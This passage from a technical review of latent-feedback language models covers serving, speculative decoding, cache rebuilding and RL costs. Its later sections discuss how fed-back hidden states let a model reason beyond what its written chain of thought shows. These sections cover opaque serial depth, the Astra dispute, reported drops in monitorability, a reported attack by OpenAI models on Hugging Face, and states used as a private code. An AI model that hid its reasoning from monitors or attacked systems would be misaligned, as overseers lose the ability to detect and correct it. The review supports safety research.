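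These controls show that models use the returned state, but not that it has to be wide. Only LIFT's experiment varied the amount of information, and its states were lists of probabilities. A more direct test would pass a hidden state through a bottleneck of a few numbers or bits and let the model learn what to encode. If most of the gain remained, access to results from deep layers would matter more than the width of the channel.

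## What does feedback cost in serving and in later training?

When a model with latent feedback generates text one token at a time, it has already computed the state it feeds back, so each token takes little extra work. Feedback adds more overhead when an ordinary Transformer would process many known tokens at once. This happens when a server checks drafted tokens, reads a prompt or rebuilds a lost cache, and when a developer trains the model on its own replies.

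### Generating one token at a time

The two matrices added in the Full-bandwidth Transformer account for less than 1% of the computation per token, but the measured slowdown is 2.3%. On one Nvidia H100 processor with vLLM, a program for serving language models, Wang and colleagues generated 214.1 tokens per second without feedback and 209.1 with it. Part of the slowdown comes from storing the latest state of every conversation and loading it before the next step. A state of 1,536 numbers takes about 3 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, however long the conversation is.

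LIFT's fusion layer is larger and adds 4.5% to the computation per token in a model with one billion parameters. Its size does not depend on the number of layers, so its share of the computation falls as models get deeper. Tirosh and colleagues calculate that it would add 0.85% in a model with 32 billion parameters.

Attention Latent Feedback adds about 1.1% to the number of operations, but every part of every layer also has to read outputs from the previous position. In a 12-layer model, this adds up to 300 reads per token. The simpler version by Xiong and colleagues, which averages the four nearest outputs, needs 90. These reads could slow decoding by more than 1.1%, because decoding speed often depends on how fast the processor can fetch data from memory.

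Feedback might also save memory. Many models limit attention in most layers to a window of recent tokens, which keeps the key-value cache small but prevents those layers from attending to older text. A state fed back from a deep layer can carry a summary of that text into every layer. Wang and colleagues suggest that models with feedback might therefore need fewer layers with full attention, but they have not tested this.

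### Checking several drafted tokens at once

The small overhead per token doesn't account for speculative decoding, a common way to speed up decoding in which a small network drafts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one run. Suppose the main model has just chosen "all" after "So long and thanks for", and the small network drafts "the" and "fish". An ordinary Transformer can process "all", "the" and "fish" in parallel, as in prefill. It keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own choice. The output follows the same probabilities as in ordinary decoding, but the main model runs fewer times.

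Latent feedback breaks this procedure. To check "fish", the model has to process "the" together with the top state from "all", which the same run is still computing. Wang and colleagues therefore described their design as incompatible with predicting several tokens at once. They suggested also training the model to predict its own future states, as NextLat does.

*Feedback Shortcut* (Huang, Ma and Liu, 2026) offers a partial solution along these lines. Its model adds the top state to the next token's embedding and has small prediction heads that draft three tokens. A learned map turns each head's internal state into a stand-in for the missing top state, so the main model can check all the drafts in one run. The next run corrects the drafted positions using states from the previous run, while also checking new drafts. This works like another parallel pass without needing a separate run. The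 model makes a token final only after one correction.

The table gives their results for models with 780 million parameters that process one request at a time. Speeds are relative to a feedback model that generates one token per run.

| Model | Training compute | Bits per byte | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer with drafts | 1.00 | 0.8379 | 2.93 |
| Latent feedback, no drafts | 1.17 | 0.8288 | 1.00 |
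| Latent feedback with Feedback Shortcut | 1.19 | 0.8287 | 2.75 |

An ordinary model would be almost three times as fast as a feedback model that uses no workaround, and the overhead of the feedback connection itself explains only a small part of that gap. The Feedback Shortcut workaround keeps the full benefit of feedback and most of the ordinary model's speed.

It matters here that only the map is trained. Huang and colleagues also trained a version in which the main model learned to read the heads' states as feedback. This reduced the errors from the stand-ins but worsened ordinary decoding to 0.8306 bits per byte, losing about a fifth of the gain from feedback.

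The method's output is still not exactly that of the feedback model, although the two sets of probabilities stayed very close in texts of 1,024 tokens. Correcting drafts takes extra computation, which adds little time when the processor handles few requests but slows it down when it handles many. With 256 requests at once, decoding was about 1.7 times as fast as without drafts and fell further behind the ordinary Transformer. A busy server could skip the corrections and match the ordinary model's speed, but it would keep only 80% to 85% of the gain from feedback. The method applies only to designs that return the top state to the input. According to Xiong and colleagues, extending it to designs like theirs, which return states to every part of every layer, remains an open problem.

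### Reading the prompt

To apply feedback exactly, a model would have to read the prompt one token at a time. At the speed Wang and colleagues measured, a 10,000-token prompt would delay the first word of the reply by about 48 seconds. Reading this way would take about as much total computation as one parallel pass, but it would leave most of the processor idle.

A server can instead read the prompt in one pass without states and use feedback only for the reply, or it can add parallel passes over the prompt, each using the states from the previous pass. Tirosh and colleagues compared these options for LIFT at all three model sizes. They scaled the scores so that LIFT without any states is at 0% and LIFT with token-by-token reading is at 100%, and averaged the results over three groups of benchmarks. In every case in the table, the model uses states while generating its answer.

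| How LIFT reads a prompt of $n$ tokens | Runs in sequence | Computation | Share of the gain from states | Share on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass without states | 1 | 1× | 37–51% | 18–26% |
| One extra pass with states | 2 | 2× | 93–104% | 89–102% |
| Token by token | $n$ | 1× | 100% | 100% |

With one extra pass over the prompt, LIFT recovers nearly all of its performance, and three or five passes barely change the scores. With only a single pass and no fed-back states, the one-billion-parameter LIFT model does no better than an ordinary Transformer trained with the same compute. Both score 51.6% on multiple-choice questions, and LIFT scores 33.9% on generated answers, against 34.8% for the ordinary model. At this size, LIFT therefore needs a second pass over the prompt to outperform the ordinary model on these benchmarks.

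Tirosh and colleagues estimate that this extra pass increases the number of passes by 17% for a five-token trivia answer and by 0.5% for a 209-token reasoned answer. However, they count a pass over the whole prompt the same as a pass over one token. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens and a reply of 200, the extra pass almost doubles the total computation and roughly doubles the wait for the first word.

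How much a model loses with a single plain pass depends on its design. Xiong and colleagues measured the loss on text that followed a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

| Model | No feedback | Feedback after the prompt only | Feedback throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 1.9660 | – | – |
| Full-bandwidth Transformer | 1.9704 | 1.9621 | 1.9522 |
| Attention Latent Feedback | 1.9668 | 1.9436 | 1.9405 |

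With a plain prompt, one that uses ordinary embeddings, Attention Latent Feedback kept 88% of its advantage over the ordinary Transformer and the Full-bandwidth Transformer kept 28%. This version of the Full-bandwidth Transformer had not been trained on texts with plain beginnings, so it had not been trained to switch from ordinary embeddings to feedback. Conversation makes the problem worse because every user message brings another switch, and in a test with alternating turns this version did worse than the ordinary Transformer. Training with plain beginnings prevents that but raises the loss on ordinary text by 0.010 nats. Attention Latent Feedback did well on both tests without such training.

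A more radical option is to divide the model into a part that processes tokens in parallel and a part that processes them in order. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, September 2026) proposes a design with 48 encoder layers and 48 decoder layers. The encoder processes all known tokens at once, and the decoder can look up its results. The decoder also receives its own previous output with every new token, including each token of the prompt. The model therefore reads and generates by the same rule, but for a prompt of 10,000 tokens it must run 480,000 decoder layer computations in sequence. Wang and colleagues mention Maglev, a 2026 design by Bo Liu and Qiang Liu, as another that separates reading the prompt from generating text.

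### Rebuilding a lost cache

Servers often delete a conversation's key-value cache to free memory and keep only the text. If the user returns, an ordinary Transformer can rebuild the cache from the text in one parallel pass. A model with feedback also needs the hidden states that were fed back as it processed each generated token, and the text does not contain them. Recomputing these states exactly takes one forward pass per generated token.

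Parallel passes over the stored text can rebuild a close approximation of the original cache. Wang and colleagues tested this on four replies to mathematics problems, averaging 420 tokens each. After three passes, the keys differed from the originals by 1.17% and the values by 1.22%. The rebuilt cache gave the same most probable next token at 99.88% of positions, or all but about two of 1,700. A fourth pass lowered the errors to just under 1.1%, and further passes, up to 32, hardly helped.

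Most of the remaining error persists even when the true states are available. When Wang and colleagues ran one parallel pass with the true states saved during decoding, the keys still differed by 0.99% and the values by 0.95%. Processors round 16-bit numbers slightly differently when they handle many tokens together instead of one by one. However, the sample was only four replies, none longer than a typical worked solution. Saving the states would avoid the approximation but take about 3 kilobytes per token, compared with a few bytes for the token itself.

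### Reinforcement learning

The same missing states complicate reinforcement learning, which requires computing the probability of each of the model's attempts under its current weights. These weights have often changed since the model wrote the attempt, so many methods scale the attempt's influence by the ratio of its current probability to its original one.

An ordinary Transformer can calculate the current probability in one parallel pass, because it already has all the tokens. With latent feedback, each prediction also depends on a returned state. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ the attempt, $p_\theta$ the model's probabilities with weights $\theta$, and $F_\theta$ a run through the model, including its attention to earlier positions. The probability of the whole attempt is then a product with one factor per token:

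$$P_\theta(\text{attempt}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, h_{t-1}), \qquad h_{t-1} = F_\theta(y_{t-1}, h_{t-2})$$

Changing the weights changes the first state, which changes the second, and so on through the attempt. The text and the weights still determine the attempt's probability exactly, but scoring an attempt of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 model runs, one after another. If the weights have not changed, the system can reuse the probabilities it recorded while the model was writing.

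Wang and colleagues propose two approximations. The first saves the hidden states when the model writes the attempt and reuses them when scoring it, so one parallel pass is enough. The saved states come from the old weights, so the result becomes less accurate as the current weights diverge from them. The second approximation recomputes the states with a few parallel passes under the current weights. After $K$ passes, each prediction reflects the latest $K$ steps of feedback. In a test of this method, the error in the probability fell sharply with the second pass and levelled off after the third.

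Small errors can still matter because they add up over a long text. If the estimated log-probability of each of 1,000 tokens were 0.001 nats too high, the estimated probability of the whole attempt would be too high by a factor of about 2.7. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

The approximations also affect what the model can learn. The weights influence each prediction directly and through the returned state, so the exact gradient has two parts:

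$$\frac{d \log p_\theta(y_t)}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y_t)}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y_t)}{\partial h_{t-1}} \cdot \frac{d h_{t-1}}{d\theta}$$

Saved states are fixed numbers, so no gradient flows back through them to the computation that produced them. The model can learn to use its states better but gets no direct signal to put more useful information into them. With $K$ parallel passes, training can carry this gradient back through up to $K-1$ feedback steps, as in pretraining. Wang and colleagues call both proposals hypothetical and have not used either in reinforcement learning.

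ByteDance Seed's training process for *Recycler* includes pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, continued pretraining and reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning is at least feasible for a model that feeds a hidden state back into its input.

Zhang's proposal avoids approximation. After every change to the weights, the Recurrent Looped Transformer discards its old caches and processes the prompt and the attempt again in order, and the gradient goes back through the entire chain. Scoring an attempt therefore takes about as many sequential steps as writing it did. Processing many attempts in parallel keeps the hardware busier but doesn't shorten the chain for any one of them. Zhang also requires the original probabilities to come from the process that produced the text. This would matter for a server that uses Feedback Shortcut, because its probabilities differ slightly from those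 of exact decoding. The design is still only a proposal, and Zhang writes that its gains in reasoning, efficiency on real hardware and behaviour in large-scale reinforcement learning "remain to be established".

### Converting existing models

Developers could avoid much of the training compute if they could add feedback to models they already have. Xiong and colleagues trained ordinary models for 75% of the planned steps, then continued each one with and without feedback on the same data. For their largest model, with four billion parameters, the last quarter was 32 billion tokens. Average accuracy on 17 benchmarks was 45.1% without feedback, 46.3% with the Full-bandwidth Transformer's connection and 47.0% with Attention Latent Feedback. The feedback models made three passes over each text in these tests, so their scores depend on a prefill that takes more compute than the ordinary model's.

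These models received feedback midway through pretraining. Wang and colleagues suggest, but have not tried, adding it to finished base models or to public checkpoints from before the final phase of pretraining, in which developers gradually reduce the size of the weight updates.

Results from other designs suggest that a short conversion can work with some methods. LIFT helped little when added late, whereas T2MLR and *The Temporal Residual* improved the mathematics scores of existing models. Both add a connection inside the layers and leave the normal token input in place, so the model does not have to relearn how to read its input. *Recycler* does change the input, but it also helped when ByteDance Seed added it late. Tang and Lu converted a model with eight billion parameters but trained it only on narrow tasks, so it is still unclear whether a large general-purpose model would keep its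 other abilities and gain enough from feedback to justify the conversion.

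## Does feedback make a model's written reasoning less informative?

In an ordinary Transformer, a result from a deep layer can return to the first layer only as a token, so a long chain of dependent steps has to appear in the text, where people can read it. Hashim (2026) reports in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that OpenAI has caught misaligned behaviour during training by monitoring a model's chain of thought. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* that written reasoning also helped investigators work out what had happened when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

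A model with latent feedback still writes a token at every step, but the token no longer has to contain the intermediate result. The model could therefore carry out many reasoning steps while its text shows only some of them.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a measure of this possibility. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation that a model can do without passing through something people can read. Researchers could simply count layers, but it is often unclear what counts as one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead describe the model as a circuit of basic operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The depth of a function $f$ is then

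$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \mathrm{length}(P)$$

$C$ stands for any circuit of manageable size that computes $f$, and $P$ for any path through it. We take the minimum because a model may do in sequence what another circuit could do in parallel. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between readable points, such as tokens.

A network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output takes nine steps to compute. The first layer takes two steps because it multiplies and then applies a simple function. The second takes four because it multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds and applies the function again. The output takes three, one for multiplication and two for addition.

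Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is usually infeasible, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the bound is $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ steps for a text of $T$ tokens, or 11,662 at the maximum length. Doubling the length adds only 20 steps, because the count restarts at every token.

### What a returned state adds

With latent feedback, the depth count no longer restarts at every token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that when hidden states replace the written reasoning, as in Coconut, the total depth is the depth of one run times the number of reasoning steps. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, apply the same rule to designs that keep the token, since the longest path can bypass the tokens through the hidden states.

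The increase depends on how many layers the returned state skips back over. The table shows the number of layers on the longest unreadable path for a 30-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens after reading the prompt once without feedback.

| Design | Layers on the longest unreadable path |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 30 |
| Recurrent depth, all layers run four times per token | 120 |
| Recurrent state that stays in its own layer | 30 + 999 = 1,029 |
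| Feedback within a block of six layers | 30 + 999 × 6 = 6,024 |
| Top state returned to the input | 30 × 1,000 = 30,000 |

In the last case, the whole computation is no longer than an ordinary model's, but an ordinary model's computation has to pass through a readable token every 30 layers.

Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also give a rough formula for the depth of one run, counted in basic operations. With $L$ layers, hidden states of length $d$ and texts of $S$ tokens, it is

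$$L\left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The Full-bandwidth Transformer has 24 layers, hidden states of 1,536 numbers and training texts of 8,192 tokens, which gives about 1,800. With feedback, ten generated tokens are enough to exceed 17,000, the highest value that Sheffield and colleagues found for any open model that reasons in text. A 600-token solution to a mathematics problem reaches about a million.

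State-space models such as Mamba also pass a state from token to token, but their opaque serial depth is only moderately higher than a Transformer's. Their updates can be merged in pairs, so a much shallower circuit can compute the same function.

### How much of this depth do models use?

Opaque serial depth limits what a model could work out without writing it down, but it doesn't measure how much the model actually leaves out of its written reasoning. The best available evidence on that is indirect. Wang and colleagues compared the length of the Full-bandwidth Transformer's solutions with feedback on and off. Before instruction tuning, and without worked examples in the prompt, the models often wrote shorter solutions to MATH-500 problems with feedback on. This was true of the model trained on 200 billion tokens and of those trained on 400 billion.

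The effect was weaker after instruction tuning or when the prompt contained examples. Differences in average length across six tests were small and mixed. The first four rows are from the base model. The last two test instruction following and writing, and are from the instruction-tuned model.

| Test | Tokens, feedback off | Tokens, feedback on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 242.1 | 234.5 | −3% |
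| MATH-500 | 619.5 | 607.2 | −2% |
| HumanEval | 131.7 | 137.8 | +5% |
| MBPP | 84.3 | 78.4 | −7% |
| IFEval | 400.0 | 375.4 | −6% |
| WritingBench | 688.8 | 643.2 | −7% |

On GSM8K, the solutions got slightly shorter while accuracy generally rose. On MATH-500, feedback did not consistently improve the base models' accuracy, so it is less clear that the shorter text reflects reasoning done outside the text. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training examples caused the weaker effect. Ordinary models or people wrote these examples step by step, so a model that learns to imitate them also learns to write everything out. Training the model on its own solutions might preserve the shorter style, but they have not tried this.

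Length is also a crude measure of how informative the reasoning is, because a shorter solution may omit only filler, while a long one may still omit a step that a monitor needs. A direct test would compare how much a monitor learns from the text in each mode, but Wang and colleagues measured only length and accuracy. They do state that feedback makes monitoring harder, because the model does more unwritten computation between steps of its reasoning.

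The filler-token test in *The Temporal Residual* is the clearest sign that a carried state can replace written steps. In that test, the feedback model nearly doubled its GSM8K accuracy as long as it could carry its state forward. A reader would see only the question, the filler and the answer.

Another result suggests that the Full-bandwidth Transformer uses only a small part of its available depth. Three parallel passes were enough to rebuild its key-value cache almost exactly, even though they can carry a result through only two feedback steps. The solutions in that test apparently did not depend on hundreds of consecutive unwritten steps. But the test covered only four solutions, and reinforcement learning might train a larger model to rely on longer chains.

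### Can people read the states themselves?

The calculations above treat every returned state as unreadable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to judge whether a state is readable. One is to test whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the state alone. The other is to look at what training optimised the state for. Chains of thought are readable largely because models first learn to write by imitating people.

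Sheffield and colleagues turn the second approach into a rule. An output counts as readable if the model learned to produce it from human-understandable material, later training adds no new kinds of output, and the model doesn't learn to use the tokens as a code for some other type of data. Hidden states and soft tokens fail this test, as do the lists of probabilities in LIFT. Developers can apply the rule before training, but it counts a chain of thought as readable even if reinforcement learning has garbled it. A low opaque serial depth therefore doesn't guarantee informative text.

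States built from token probabilities might still be easier to read than hidden states, because each number refers to a known word or piece of a word. The closest test is in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), which studied a different kind of model. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts a whole block of text and revises all of it in up to 48 steps. Between steps, it passes on the current tokens and a soft token for each position. DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, if the soft tokens are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable.

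Engels and colleagues found that they could limit each soft token to its eight most probable components, or to those with a probability of at least 3%, without lowering scores on mathematics, science and programming tests. Most components above the 3% threshold were guesses at the final token in that position or a nearby one, or words with a similar meaning. In tests, a monitor could learn about as much from DiffusionGemma's output as from Gemma 4's. Engels and colleagues warn that this may not hold for other designs, or after a large amount of reinforcement learning that rewards only outcomes.

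LIFT's states may be harder to summarise than DiffusionGemma's. Keeping only the 16 most probable tokens removed almost half of LIFT's perplexity gain, so the less probable tokens seem to matter more. The probabilities also don't have to keep their usual meaning. LIFT-RNN, for example, could use them as a private code on the S5 task. The language models have less freedom to do this because they learn to match a teacher's predictions for most of training. Tirosh and colleagues evaluated LIFT on prediction and task performance, but whether people can read its states has not been measured.

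### The dispute over Astra

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* brought these questions to a wider public on 1 September 2026. Citing an anonymous source, it reported that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model used recurrent depth. Commentators discussed the reported technique as a step towards "neuralese", which Hashim explains as a model's internal reasoning in a form people cannot reliably understand.

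Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. According to Kahn, several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*). He said the computational depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra used recurrent depth, and promised more details of its architecture later.

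Recurrent depth lengthens the computation between two tokens, but the result still has to return to the first layer as a token, so this is not latent feedback across tokens. Looped models can write out their reasoning like any other Transformer, so Kahn's claim that the final answer is their only readable output is not true in general. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, also notes that looped models can write out their reasoning, and adds that a larger ordinary model could need fewer written steps too. One version of recurrent depth, which Geiping and colleagues also proposed, is an exception because its repetitions share a key-value cache. An early repetition at a new token can then read what a late repetition computed at a previous token, so the unreadable path grows with every token, as in latent feedback.

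If Pachocki's figure covers the whole path between readable tokens, Astra cannot be carrying a hidden state across a long reply, because that would multiply the depth by hundreds or thousands. Outsiders cannot check the figure, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth. The figure is also compatible with a real increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues think the models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models.

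OpenAI's own tests then showed a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for the model, GPT-6 Astra, compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, which cites the system card. OpenAI says that it takes the trend seriously and that preserving monitorability is a core goal of its research. The cause is uncertain: Pachocki had said that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, while Sheffield and colleagues consider greater depth a plausible major contributor. In November, they still said that press reports suggested Astra used recurrent depth, but that OpenAI had not confirmed it.

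### Preserving readable text or reading hidden states

Pachocki also co-authored *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the 2025 paper that urged developers to preserve readable reasoning. The paper, whose contributors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, calls such reasoning a "unique" but "fragile" opportunity for safety. It also asked developers to report how well they can monitor their models, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, has since called for an industry standard with technical specifications. Sheffield and colleagues propose that developers publish the opaque serial depth of their models, because they can calculate it before committing to an expensive training run.

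Raschka's comparison with larger models is a fair objection to treating every increase in depth as a break with current practice, but it applies less well to latent feedback. Open models have become deeper only slowly in recent years, whereas feeding the top state back to the input multiplies the depth by the number of tokens in the reply.

Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring the hidden states directly with probes, small predictors trained to detect particular information. But the probes that worked almost perfectly in their synthetic tests each looked for one known fact with two possible values. A probe for deception would need reliable examples of deception, and it could miss problems that nobody had thought to look for but that a person might notice in written reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues support research on methods for reading hidden states, but they doubt that these methods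 can fully replace readable reasoning and expect them to become less effective as models grow.
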